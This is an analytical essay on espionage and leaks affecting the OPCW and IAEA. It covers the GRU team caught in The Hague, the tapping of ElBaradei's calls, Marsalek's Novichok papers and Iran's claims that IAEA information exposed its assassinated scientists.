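In July 2020 the European Union put the four men on its first sanctions list for cyberattacks, which froze any assets they had in the EU and banned them from entering it. The sanctions make it hard for them to repeat such a trip, but have had little visible effect on the GRU. According to NRC, the GRU sent phishing emails to the OPCW a month after the expulsion. The Dutch defence ministry has since accused the same unit of trying to hack several Dutch ministries to get information about military support for Ukraine, the Odessa Journal reported.

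### Russia's explanation

Russia first responded by denying the allegations, which foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called "big fantasies". On 8 October the ministry said in a statement carried by TASS that the men were technical experts on a routine trip, and that their equipment was for testing the embassy's computer networks against hackers. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov complained that the Dutch had detained the men without letting them contact the embassy, and said it had looked like "a misunderstanding", according to TASS's *Nothing secret about Russian specialists’ Hague trip, Lavrov assures*. The ministry added that Russian envoys often stayed at the Marriott next to the OPCW, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia dismisses suspected spy hacking as routine trip to The Hague* (2018).

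Parts of this story are credible. The men arrived openly and an embassy official met them. The embassy is near the OPCW, and professional testers do use some of the same tools. The tickets to Bern also have an innocent explanation, since Russia has an embassy there. The ministry accepted that the Russian state had sent the men and that the equipment was theirs. It also said that the defence ministry, to which the GRU belongs, helps to run Russia's missions abroad. The dispute is therefore only about the purpose of the trip.

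The evidence does not support the explanation that this was an inspection of the embassy's network. The antenna was under a jacket in a car whose boot faced the OPCW, and testing the embassy's network would not involve aiming at another building. An embassy inspection also does not explain why Serebriakov looked up a chemical laboratory in Spiez. His equipment had also been in the Lausanne conference hotel during the 2016 break-in. Lavrov did not address any of this evidence when he dismissed the accusations.

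Russia's behaviour in April is also hard to reconcile with its account. Lavrov said that neither government had made a formal complaint at the time. If embassy technicians had lost their equipment and been denied their right to contact the embassy, Russia would have had good reason to protest, but it did so only after the case became public. Lab52 considered whether the men did inspect the embassy and used the visit as cover for the attack on the OPCW, which is possible but would not help Russia's defence. The evidence that they tried to hack the OPCW is about as strong as evidence of espionage usually gets without a trial.

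### The laboratory finding that Lavrov quoted

On 14 April 2018, the day after the MIVD caught the four men and long before the public heard of them, Lavrov said in a speech in Moscow that Spiez had analysed the Salisbury samples and found traces of the toxic chemical BZ and the substances used to make it. He read out parts of a laboratory report dated 27 March, according to The Peninsula, and said that BZ had been in the arsenals of the United States, Britain and other NATO countries but never in Russia's. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he asked why the OPCW's report had left out the finding.

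Spiez could not answer him. Its spokesman, Andreas Bucher, said in TASS's *Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson* that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW barred it from confirming or denying anything. The OPCW had earlier refused a Russian request to name the laboratories. WADA had faced the same problem with its altered medical records.

On 18 April, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council, the smaller group of member states that oversees its work, that a BZ precursor known as 3Q had been in a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared that sample as a quality check, and it was unrelated to the material from Salisbury. Two of the designated laboratories had correctly reported the 3Q, and the OPCW's full report had recorded it. Apart from the 3Q, the laboratories had identified no chemical other than the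 nerve agent. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) contains these remarks and his promise that the secretariat would not respond in public to statements by individual states.

Üzümcü's account fits how such checks work. A laboratory shows that its methods are reliable by finding the chemical planted in a control sample, and it would list that chemical in its results. Lavrov may therefore have quoted a genuine document but given it the wrong meaning. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the laboratory reports remain confidential. But Üzümcü was speaking to governments that already had the full report and could check whether it mentioned 3Q, so a false claim would have been very risky. The Moscow Times (2018) reported the next day that Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical.

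Lavrov's version has several other problems. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) noted that he had called BZ a nerve agent, though it is a psychoactive drug that disorients people. It also noted that the Soviet Union had developed its own variant of BZ. Lavrov argued that the Skripals' symptoms fitted BZ better, but by his own description its effects last up to four days, and the Skripals spent weeks in hospital. In the same speech he confirmed that the samples contained the Novichok agent A-234, so even by his account BZ would have been an additional poison.

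It is harder to say how Lavrov got the laboratory report. If it was genuine, he should not have had it, because the OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full analyses, in order to protect the laboratories' identities. Russia could have learned about the 3Q from the OPCW's report. It could also have guessed the laboratory's name, since the Swiss foreign ministry had said on 27 March that it was waiting for the results of investigations into the poisoning, which largely indicated that Spiez was involved. Neither would explain how Lavrov had a text he could read aloud. He said that he had received the information on condition of anonymity.

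The four men in The Hague cannot have been Lavrov's source, at least on that trip, because the MIVD stopped them outside the OPCW four days before they were due to leave for Switzerland. Spiez said that it had fended off an earlier attempt by hackers to steal data. The document might have come from an undetected break-in, a person inside the laboratory or the OPCW, or a friendly official in some government. The GRU's interest in Spiez as late as April suggests, if anything, that it did not yet have lasting access to the laboratory's computers. Üzümcü did not accuse Russia of theft when he answered Lavrov, and no government has published evidence of one. The link between the BZ claim and the spying therefore remains a suspicion based mostly on timing.

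### Protection by the host state

The OPCW did not catch the GRU team, and perhaps no organisation of its kind could have. It can secure its own network, but unlike the Dutch authorities, it cannot follow people from an airport, receive tips from British intelligence or order anyone out of the country. A Russian mistake may also have helped the MIVD. NRC reported that Konstantin Bakhtin, a GRU officer at the embassy who was involved in the operation, constantly telephoned Moscow, and that these calls may have given the operation away.

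After the case, the OPCW said the Netherlands was responsible for protecting its headquarters, and the Dutch government gave this duty as its reason for intervening. In 2022 the Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, announced that it had stopped a Russian intelligence officer from starting an internship at another international body in The Hague, the International Criminal Court, which was investigating possible war crimes in Ukraine. According to the AIVD (2022), the officer was an "illegal", a spy living under a false identity, and would have had access to the court's building and systems as an intern.

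The host country's protection ends at the Dutch border. The four men would have been in another country by 17 April, and an OPCW inspector in a foreign hotel is about as exposed as the anti-doping officials were in Rio and Lausanne. Protection also depends on the host. A body based in a country with a weaker intelligence service, or in one less willing to confront a great power, might never have learned that the car was there.

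The host state also has its own interests. In 2025 the Dutch intelligence services publicly concluded that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. The Dutch government noted in its briefing material that the OPCW had not yet attributed such use to Russia, and that Russia was trying to prevent it from doing so. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* then cited the joint Dutch and German findings. The accusation may well be correct, and it gives the Dutch a strong reason to protect the OPCW from the GRU. But it also makes the state that guards the OPCW's headquarters a party to a dispute before the organisation. Russia can use this to question the OPCW's neutrality, even if the Dutch never abuse their position.

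The MIVD would itself be well placed to spy on the OPCW. A service that can detect an antenna in a car park also has the skill to listen to the building the antenna was targeting, and the OPCW would have little chance of noticing. There is no sign that the MIVD has done this, but it is also the only organisation likely to discover such an operation.

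## Member states that tap or leak: the IAEA director's phone and the Novichok papers

Member states other than the host can also spy on a verification body. *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004), a Washington Post story, reported that the United States, a member of the IAEA's board, had intercepted dozens of phone calls made or received by the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei. The United States was trying to remove him at the time. In July 2020 the Financial Times reported that Jan Marsalek, a businessman whom British authorities later identified as a Russian spy, had shown people confidential OPCW papers on the Salisbury poisoning. The papers apparently came from Austria, which had received them lawfully as a member state. Nobody has shown that either case required a break-in at headquarters.

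### The intercepted calls

ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, had led the IAEA since 1997 and was seeking a third term. Three American officials told Linzer that the Bush administration held intercepts of his conversations with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to oust him, but had not found any. The officials had read the intercepts and said these contained no evidence of "nefarious conduct", as *Wiretapping ElBaradei*, a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, noted.

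In public, the US administration opposed ElBaradei on procedural grounds, citing a non-binding recommendation by some UN members in Geneva that nobody should lead a UN body for more than two terms. Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* also describes a disagreement over policy. Some Western officials were unhappy that he would not say that Iran's many safeguards violations should lead the board to find it in non-compliance, a finding that would have sent the matter to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. The Washington Post (2005), introducing an interview with him, suggested an older grievance, his correct judgment before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the country had no nuclear weapons.

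The two-term rule was a weak argument for removing a director whom other governments wanted to keep. Proof that he had secretly helped Iran would have been much stronger, which probably explains the interest in his calls. A government that gives the IAEA intelligence also has a legitimate reason to worry that the agency's director might pass secrets to the inspected state. But the officials described a search for material to use against him, and it continued alongside a political campaign.

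It is unclear how the Americans got the calls. Mail & Guardian's *US tapped ElBaradei calls* (2004) describes an eavesdropping mission begun to discredit him. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Found Spying on Head Of UN Atomic Watchdog* (2004) reports that the United States tapped his phones. Linzer opens with the more limited claim that the administration had his calls with Iranian diplomats and was going through them. American intelligence would have wanted to listen to those diplomats anyway, so it may have recorded ElBaradei from the Iranian end of the line and only later searched the recordings for something to use against him. In that case, a more secure telephone in Vienna would not have protected him on an ordinary call.

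The evidence is stronger than a rival's accusation because the officials were describing their own government's actions, but it falls short of an official attribution because they spoke anonymously. They may also have had their own motives. Linzer reported that senior officials disagreed about how hard to push for ElBaradei's removal and how much diplomatic damage it would do, so an opponent of the campaign could have leaked the story to stop it. The story was also plausible given other reports from the time. In March 2003 the Observer revealed an NSA order for more eavesdropping on UN diplomats before the Security Council's vote on Iraq. In 2004 Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, said that British spies had eavesdropped on the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan.

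The campaign failed mainly because Washington had no candidate. It had wanted Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, to stand, but he would not. "You can't beat somebody with nobody," one American policymaker told the Post. Officials also confirmed that the administration then turned to an "orchestrated campaign" of anonymous leaks against ElBaradei. He declined to comment when the story of the intercepts broke, and diplomats in Vienna thought the story had helped him. "It only reinforces ElBaradei," a European diplomat said, according to Dawn.

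Nobody stood against Mohamed ElBaradei, the United States dropped its opposition, and the board reappointed him in 2005. His critics did not change their minds, and in February 2009, while he was still director general, he had to answer a claim by former Bush administration officials that he had played down Iran's nuclear ambitions to prevent an American attack (Washington Post, *Transcript of Director General Mohamed ElBaradei Interview with Lally Weymouth*, 2009).

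The interception may have made the director general's work harder, although it did no visible damage to the IAEA's files. Part of that work is persuading inspected states, in private talks, to allow more than the law strictly requires. Iranian diplomats who read in a newspaper that Washington had their conversations with ElBaradei had good reason to tell him less. Member states also elect the head of the agency, and intercepts could give one of them an unfair advantage in the election.

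Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggest that American interest in the IAEA outlasted the quarrel with ElBaradei. In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel used them to report that the agency was among the organisations American intelligence had targeted. Another leaked document, a 2010 certification approved by the American court that oversees foreign surveillance, lists the IAEA, the World Bank and the European Union among the bodies about which the NSA could gather intelligence. Because it is a government document, it is firmer evidence than the accounts of anonymous officials. But the certification also covered 193 countries, so the IAEA's inclusion shows only that the NSA had permission to collect intelligence on it.

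### What Marsalek had

Jan Marsalek, the Austrian chief operating officer of Wirecard, disappeared in June 2020 as the German payments company collapsed after admitting to a €1.9 billion hole in its accounts. The following month the Financial Times reported that he had used secret documents about Novichok, including its formula, in meetings in 2018. According to City AM's summary of the story, *Wirecard executive ‘touted Russian nerve gas documents’*, he was trying to win over traders to find out who was betting against Wirecard's shares.

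The Financial Times had seen four papers. Three covered two trips by OPCW specialists to Britain and explained how the teams took samples from the victims and sent them to the designated laboratories. City AM dates the trips to April and July 2018, but April is probably the date of the first report, since the first team collected its samples in March. The fourth paper was a presentation for a briefing to member states on 13 September 2018. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former commander of Britain's chemical and biological weapons regiment, said that only OPCW member states should have had such documents.

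City AM dates the meetings to the summer of 2018, which cannot be right for all four papers, because the September presentation did not yet exist. Austrian prosecutors built their case around an October 2018 request for the OPCW's report. Either Marsalek's meetings took place later than City AM reported, or he had some of the papers before the events the prosecutors described. In the second case, the prosecutors would have been looking at the wrong leak, or at only one of several.

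Most of the evidence of Marsalek's ties to Russia emerged after 2020. At a London trial that ended in 2025, prosecutors and police said he had directed teams of spies across Europe for handlers in Moscow, Holden and Tobin reported. Later that year journalists found him living in Moscow, apparently working for the FSB, according to PBS. Nobody has tried him for espionage. An Austrian indictment alleges that an intelligence officer had been acting on his orders since 2015, which would make Marsalek a Russian asset before he had the OPCW papers.

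Marsalek's known use of the Novichok papers was to impress people in finance, and investigators later found chats in which he boasted about having the formula. He did not necessarily obtain the papers for Russia, which already had the OPCW's full Salisbury report and had little need for the formula of a Soviet poison. The danger was that information about a nerve agent had reached private individuals who were under no obligation to protect it.

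### From a barcode to a courtroom

A barcode on Marsalek's copies led investigators to Austria, according to bb.lv's *High-ranking Austrian diplomat accused of leaking deadly «Novichok» formula* (2025). The OPCW presumably marks each state's copy differently to trace leaks. The barcode narrowed the search from nearly 200 governments to one, but it could not identify the person in Vienna who had leaked the papers.

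Austrian investigators suspected Johannes Peterlik, the highest-ranking civil servant in the foreign ministry from 2018 to 2020. In September 2021 they seized his phone and computer, and in October the ministry recalled him as ambassador to Indonesia, according to Daily Sabah. Investigators reportedly also had a video of a former officer of the BVT, then Austria's domestic intelligence service, with the files. Prosecutors charged Peterlik in October 2025 with abuse of office and breach of confidentiality, alleging that he had requested the secret OPCW report without official need and shown it and other papers to Egisto Ott, a former BVT chief inspector. According to Vienna.at's *Secret Report Passed On?*, prosecutors had no proof of a direct link between Peterlik and Marsalek.

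The trial opened in March 2026. The prosecutor argued that Peterlik, a lawyer, had no reason to read purely technical documents, and that Ott had photographed them and passed them to Marsalek, according to Vindobona's *The Kneissl Case and the Russian Shadow Over Ballhausplatz* (2026). Peterlik answered that it was his duty to judge whether the documents mattered to foreign policy. Ott, called as a witness, said that they had come to his mailbox from an anonymous sender.

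On 22 April the court acquitted Peterlik of every charge. It found that he had a clear official reason for his request, a meeting with the Russian ambassador, according to News.at's *Freispruch für Ex-Spitzenbeamten Peterlik rechtskräftig* (2026). The prosecutors withdrew their appeal in July, making the acquittal final. *Nach Suspendierung* (Lindorfer, 2026) reported that the presiding judge had stressed that the court acquitted him "out of conviction" and not merely because it doubted his guilt. By then his suspension from the ministry had lasted nearly five years. In August 2026 he still faced disciplinary proceedings, which the ministry had paused during the criminal case.

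In Ott's own trial, by contrast, a Vienna court convicted him on 20 May 2026 of spying for Russia and several other offences, including bribery, and sentenced him to four years and one month in prison (Brussels Signal, *Former Austrian intelligence officer convicted of spying for Russia*, 2026). He had denied the charges. His spying consisted of helping Russia to hunt down opponents and selling it state laptops and phones at Marsalek's request (Murphy, *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds*, 2026). The conviction makes him a plausible link in the chain to Marsalek, but it does not prove that he supplied the OPCW papers. The verdict came from a first-instance court, and in July prosecutors charged Ott and his former superior, Martin Weiss, with a further breach of secrecy (News.at, *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott*, 2026).

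Germany's federal government told parliament that federal prosecutors had received indications in 2020 that the BVT had been running Marsalek as an informant, but had found too little evidence for a German case (Bundesregierung, 2021). The members of parliament who asked the question wrote that Marsalek was suspected of having received four OPCW reports from his BVT handler. The government did not confirm this, and it classified part of its answer.

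The Austrian origin of the papers is well supported, and nobody seriously disputes that Marsalek had them. How they got from an Austrian office to him has not been proved. If Ott told the truth about his mailbox, someone whom investigators have not publicly identified put the papers in it.

The case is also awkward for the IAEA because Austria is its host state, and Austria's domestic intelligence service, the BVT, had employed a man now convicted of spying for Russia. The offences reported from his trial do not concern the IAEA, and Austria has replaced the BVT with a new service. But a verification body cannot choose or vet the people its host assigns to protect it.

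### What headquarters security cannot prevent

Staff at a verification body can partly protect their work conversations from interception by encrypting calls and discussing sensitive matters in person. But a third state may already have tapped the other person's phone, and a director general has to talk to diplomats to do the job.

The OPCW sent out the Novichok papers legitimately because governments had to read them, and after that their security depended on each recipient. The leak in Vienna would have happened even if the OPCW's network had been perfectly secure and the Dutch had found every antenna hidden in a parked car. Governments can likewise leak IAEA reports on Iran to the press because they receive copies.

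The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each of the OPCW's 193 member states has a probability p of losing a particular paper in a year, and the losses are independent, the probability that at least one loses it is 1 − (1 − p)^193. With p at one in a thousand, which would be a very good record for a government ministry, this is about 18 per cent. With p at one in 200, it is about 62 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and they surely differ between states, but even if most members are careful, one badly run office is enough to lose a widely distributed paper.

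The barcode helped the OPCW by making a leak traceable, which should make governments more careful. An internal paper in the Austrian prosecutors' file described serious damage to the country's reputation and its cooperation with other states. The threat of such damage deters a government that values this cooperation, but is a weaker deterrent to an official who leaks for money or to help another state. It also came too late to keep the formula from Marsalek.

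Limiting access to people with an official need to read a paper protects it less than it seems to. In acquitting Peterlik, the court accepted that the head of a foreign ministry's civil service had a proper reason to read a chemical report before seeing an ambassador, and a senior official in almost any ministry could give a similar reason. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a request was honest, and the OPCW would not normally know that anyone had made it.

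Leaving sensitive details out of a report before distributing it is more reliable than trusting every recipient to keep them secret. In 2020, after the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent, Germany gave all OPCW members the organisation's classified report without the structural formulas. The German government said it did this to prevent proliferation. A leak from any ministry would have been embarrassing but would not have revealed the formulas.

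Member states receive the OPCW's reports so that they can check its work, and removing sensitive details makes this harder. Without the full Salisbury report, they could not have checked Üzümcü's answer to Lavrov about BZ. The more the OPCW removes, the more those governments must take on trust, and the more easily a state that dislikes a conclusion can say that the missing pages contradict it. A formula is easy to leave out, since few foreign ministries need one to decide whether they believe the laboratories. The account of how the teams took and divided the samples is harder to cut, because a sceptical government would want to read it, even though it would also help someone trying to deceive the next inspection.

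## Iran's accusations over the scientists killed between 2010 and 2020

Iran alleges that information from the IAEA helped assassins find the people behind its nuclear programme. Between January 2010 and November 2020, attackers killed five men with reported links to the programme and wounded a sixth.

| Date | Target | Work | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Massoud Ali-Mohammadi | Professor of particle physics, University of Tehran | Bomb on a motorcycle outside his home; died |
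| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, Shahid Beheshti University | Bomb attached to his car from a motorcycle; died |
| 29 November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi | Nuclear physicist, Shahid Beheshti University | Same method, almost the same moment; survived |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Postgraduate student of electrical engineering | Gunmen on a motorcycle; died |
| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Procurement manager, Natanz enrichment plant | Magnetic bomb on his car; died, as did a colleague |
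| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Alleged head of Iran's nuclear weapons work | Remote-controlled machine gun; died |

Published counts differ. As of January 2012, Security Council Report (2012), a research group that follows the UN Security Council, counted six assassinations since 2007, while Shane (2012), in *Adversaries of Iran Said to Be Stepping Up Covert Actions*, counted five scientists killed. Some lists include Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a professor whose 2007 death Iranian authorities attributed to a gas leak, and some include Abbasi, who survived.

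Israel has neither confirmed nor denied responsibility, although one Israeli minister called the charge "completely baseless" in 2012. The United States denied involvement. A former senior American intelligence official said that the Israelis "just smile" when Americans ask (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). Western intelligence sources have also reportedly attributed several of the killings to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Israel was therefore likely responsible, but this does not explain how Mossad chose the men.

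### Iran's charges and the IAEA's answers

Iran was already at odds with the IAEA's inspectors when the killings began to multiply. In June 2010 it barred two of them, claiming that they had leaked "false" information about its programme. In early December, days after Shahriari's death, the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said on state television that there were foreign spies among the inspectors. The Southeast Missourian reported that he named nobody and that the IAEA had no comment. Gulf News' *Iran says UN agency sending spies, not inspectors* reported the remark alongside Iran's account of the killing, but did not quote Moslehi connecting the two. On 10 December, Iran's UN ambassador wrote to the Security Council about the attacks on Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari and Abbasi. His letter, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative*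 (2010), blamed "certain quarters" and did not mention the IAEA.

Iran made the charge explicitly in November 2011, after the IAEA published a report on Iran's suspected weapons research. Iran's envoy in Vienna, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the director general, Yukiya Amano, that releasing scientists' names had made them targets for Israeli and American intelligence. According to Kreider and Momtaz, the report named only one scientist, and the IAEA declined to comment on the letter. Four of the six attacks had already taken place, so the report could not have exposed the men targeted in them. Soltanieh was also objecting to the publication of names, not alleging a secret leak.

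After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Ramin Mehmanparast, alleged that people who had come to Iran "under the pretext of inspecting" its facilities had identified scientists and given their names to terrorist groups. The emptywheel blog post *Once Again, Iran Protests IAEA Leaks* (2014) reproduces the quotation from Press TV. The student news agency ISNA reported on 15 January 2012 that he blamed those who had disclosed the names (*Iran blames countries disclose names of scientists*, 2012).

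Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, took the accusation to the Security Council on 19 January. According to RFE/RL, he said there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used information from UN bodies, including the council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists. He added that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and took this as a sign that UN agencies might have leaked information about him.

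The IAEA answered the next day. "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him," its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, wrote in an email quoted by the Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012). This went further than denying a leak, since the agency could not have exposed a man it did not know. She did not address Al Habib's complaint about the sanctions list, which was the Security Council's responsibility.

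Iran did not always allege a leak. On 17 January, two days before Al Habib spoke, Soltanieh wrote to the chairman of the IAEA's board and asked member states to act against attacks on nuclear scientists. The letter, which the agency circulated as the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), does not allege a leak. Soltanieh may have left the accusation out for tactical reasons, since he wanted the board's sympathy and a senior IAEA delegation was due in Tehran at the end of the month. The omission is therefore weak evidence about what Iran believed.

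### Abbasi's speech

Abbasi became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months after the bomb wounded him. In his address to the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna on 17 September 2012, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (Abbasi, 2012), he accused the secretariat of "indifference" to the killings and warned that "terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the Agency" and might be secretly making its decisions. He also said that attackers had targeted other specialists and people who negotiated with the IAEA, and that Iran's security forces had protected them. He did not say that the IAEA had passed on anyone's name.

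As specific evidence, Abbasi said that explosives had cut the power lines to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 17 August 2012, and that an IAEA inspector had asked for an unannounced inspection early the next morning. He asked who else could have got in so quickly to record the damage. The suspicious timing could easily have been a coincidence, because inspectors visited Fordow often. A planned damage check would also have required the inspector to know about the attack in advance, and Abbasi offered no evidence of that.

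Abbasi had a better argument about the IAEA's reports. They gave the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the exact amount of enriched material, so a saboteur could measure the effect of an attack by comparing one report with the next. Abbasi said he had shown Amano a device with explosives hidden inside it that May and asked him to stop publishing such figures, but that the next report had been more detailed. The IAEA included this information so that its board could follow Iran's programme, and saboteurs could use it without a spy inside the agency. The reports did not contain the personal details an assassin would need.

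The IAEA's first statement about Amano's meeting with Abbasi did not address the allegation, according to The Herald. A month later Amano told an audience in London that the allegation was "baseless" and that he had not wanted to "dignify" it with an official answer, The Peninsula's *IAEA chief says Iran's remarks baseless* (2012) reported. Declining to answer officially was a reasonable diplomatic choice, but it gave outsiders nothing they could check. The IAEA would have struggled to prove its innocence in public anyway, because publishing the names in its files would have exposed more people.

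After Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, suggested that Israel was behind it. Days later, Iran protested about a leaked IAEA report on new centrifuges at Natanz, according to Press TV. Since the war of June 2025, in which an Israeli strike killed Abbasi, Iranian officials have again claimed that the agency endangered scientists.

### What others could have known about each man

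Judging the accusation fairly requires asking, for each victim, whether the IAEA could have known that he mattered and whether the killers could have learned it elsewhere. Besides a name, the killers needed a reason to choose that person, and then his home, car and daily route. The IAEA may have known why some of these men mattered, but it had no reason to record when they left for work.

Abbasi is the easiest case because the Security Council put him on its sanctions list on 24 March 2007, with Resolution 1747, more than three and a half years before the bomb. The published list (UN Security Council 2012) describes him as a senior defence ministry scientist "working closely with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh-Mahabadi", so anyone with internet access could learn his name and why he might matter. Al Habib had a point when he complained about the list, but it was a public document from a different UN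 body, and governments adopted it to freeze people's assets. It probably also drew on what Western intelligence already knew, in which case Mossad would have learned little from it.

Fakhrizadeh was on the same list, but by the time he died Israel knew much more about him and did not need an IAEA leak to identify him. On the night of 31 January 2018 Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran where Iran had hidden the records of its former nuclear weapons project. They cut open six of the 32 safes and left after about six and a half hours with some 50,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Israel had reportedly found the building through agents in Iran and intercepted communications. Iran called the story absurd, but American and British officials judged the documents genuine. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive on television that April and told viewers to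 remember Fakhrizadeh's name.

Israel took the archive in 2018, six years after Ahmadi Roshan died, so the archive cannot explain the earlier killings and is only indirect evidence about them. A service that could find its secret warehouse may well have had good sources in Tehran in 2010, but it may also have developed them between 2010 and 2018.

Ali-Mohammadi had published about 53 articles and letters, so his name was public. He also had links with SESAME, a research centre in Jordan whose members include Iran and Israel. But his publications were in theoretical physics, and an assassin could not have learned from them that he had any role in a weapons programme. The stolen archive reportedly shows that he took part in discussions about dividing the programme into open and secret parts. If so, the killers knew or correctly guessed that he was involved. They may have learned it from an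 Iranian source. Nothing in the public record shows that the IAEA knew it in 2010.

Iran's own investigation supports the idea of an Israeli source. Naharnet's *Iran Says it Arrested 10 People Linked to Mossad* reported that Majid Jamali Fashi, whom Iran later executed for the killing, had confessed to training near Tel Aviv and being briefed on Ali-Mohammadi. Western intelligence officials reportedly confirmed his account. Iranian confessions need to be treated with caution, however, because Maziyar Ebrahimi, whom Iran also accused over the killings, was later cleared and said that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. Even if Jamali Fashi's confession was truthful, it would show only that Mossad had a file on Ali-Mohammadi, not who supplied the information in it.

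**Shahriari** specialised in neutron transport, the study of how neutrons move through material, which is essential to reactor design and also matters for weapons. He worked with Iran's atomic energy organisation, the IAEA's main counterpart in Iran. A foreign service looking for Iranians with useful skills could have found him through his field and university alone. The IAEA could also have come across him through his work for the organisation, though Iran's letter about his death did not suggest this.

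Iranian officials' statements about Rezaeinejad are hard to reconcile. Moslehi said that he had nothing to do with the nuclear issue. If that was true, the IAEA had little reason to know of him, and the accusation fails in his case. But Abbasi included him in the list of murdered specialists he gave in Vienna. The Associated Press, citing a foreign official and a former UN inspector, reported that Rezaeinejad had worked on high-voltage switches, which can help to detonate a nuclear weapon. Kreider and Momtaz mention an unconfirmed report in an Israeli intelligence publication that he had been seen every day at a nuclear laboratory in northern Tehran. If the report was accurate, someone was watching the laboratory, which is a more direct way to identify an employee than through an inspector's file.

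Ahmadi Roshan's killing is the strongest case for Iran's accusation. He was not on the sanctions list, he was only 32, and as a manager he was less likely than a professor to have published research. He worked at Natanz, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly. If he met them shortly before he died, as Al Habib said, they could have learned who he was.

The IAEA's denial and Al Habib's statement may both be honest. An inspector can meet a plant's managers without recording all their names, so a spokeswoman who searches the files a day after an accusation may find nothing. Iran could do a lot to settle the question, because its officials accompany inspectors and would know whom they met, where and when.

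Mossad could also have found Ahmadi Roshan through his purchasing work, without any help from the IAEA, though nobody has shown that it did. He was in charge of buying for Natanz, according to Shane, and Abbasi told the General Conference that Iran looked for its equipment on the global market. Iran has long said that foreign services sold it faulty parts as part of a sabotage campaign. A service that interferes with a plant's purchases has to watch the plant's suppliers, and would sooner or later notice who was placing the orders.

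### From holding a name to leaking it

Al Habib argued that because Ahmadi Roshan had met IAEA inspectors and was killed soon afterwards, the inspectors may have leaked his identity. Even if both facts are true, they show only that the IAEA had an opportunity to leak it, not that anybody did. The same reasoning would implicate his colleagues, his suppliers and the Iranian officials who escorted the inspectors, since they also knew who he was.

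How much suspicion the killers' knowledge should create depends on how easily they could have got it elsewhere. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the IAEA passed on a particular man's identity, and assumes that a leak would certainly have reached the killers. Let q be the probability that they would have identified him without the IAEA. Once it is clear that they did identify him, Bayes' rule puts the suspicion at

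0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

If three other independent sources each had an even chance of supplying the information, q would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, and the suspicion would rise only from 10 to about 11 per cent. With a single other source that had a one-in-ten chance, it would rise to about 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the six cases should be judged differently. q was close to one for Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say what it was for Ahmadi Roshan.

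This also requires the sources to be independent. If the Security Council's list was based on Western intelligence, the two are largely one source, and counting them separately makes the innocent explanation look stronger than it is.

Information also went to the IAEA. Iran said that its enemies had forged the material behind the November 2011 report and supplied it to the agency. If a hostile service gave the IAEA a scientist's name, finding that name in the agency's files would not show that the agency had leaked it. Iran's two complaints are in tension, because enemies who were giving the IAEA information about the programme had less need to steal it from the agency.

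A foreign service with a dozen suspects might still have wanted the IAEA's opinion on which of them mattered. An inspector who had watched a meeting and seen which engineer answered the difficult questions could have narrowed the list. This is the most plausible form of Iran's accusation, and a list of published names does not refute it. Such help would also leave little trace, since an inspector could pass on an impression in conversation without copying a file.

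Clearing the IAEA in one case does not clear it in the others. Abbasi's entry on a public list does not explain how the killers found Ahmadi Roshan, and proof that an inspector had betrayed Ahmadi Roshan would not show that anyone had betrayed Ali-Mohammadi. The cases are linked only in that the same service probably carried them out. If it had its own agents for one killing, it probably used them in others. Moslehi himself said in 2012 that two networks behind the assassinations had links with the intelligence services of Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

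### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the date Mossad became interested in Ahmadi Roshan. If it was already following him before he first met inspectors, that meeting cannot have led it to him. If its interest began just afterwards, the accusation would be much stronger. Only Israel is likely to have such records, and it does not admit to the killings.

The IAEA could check whether its files contained each of the six names before that man was attacked, when staff entered the name, and who opened the records. If a name was missing, that would largely rule out the claim that someone copied it from the files, though an inspector could still have remembered the man's face and talked about him. A neutral examiner could search for only these six names, without publishing information about anyone still alive.

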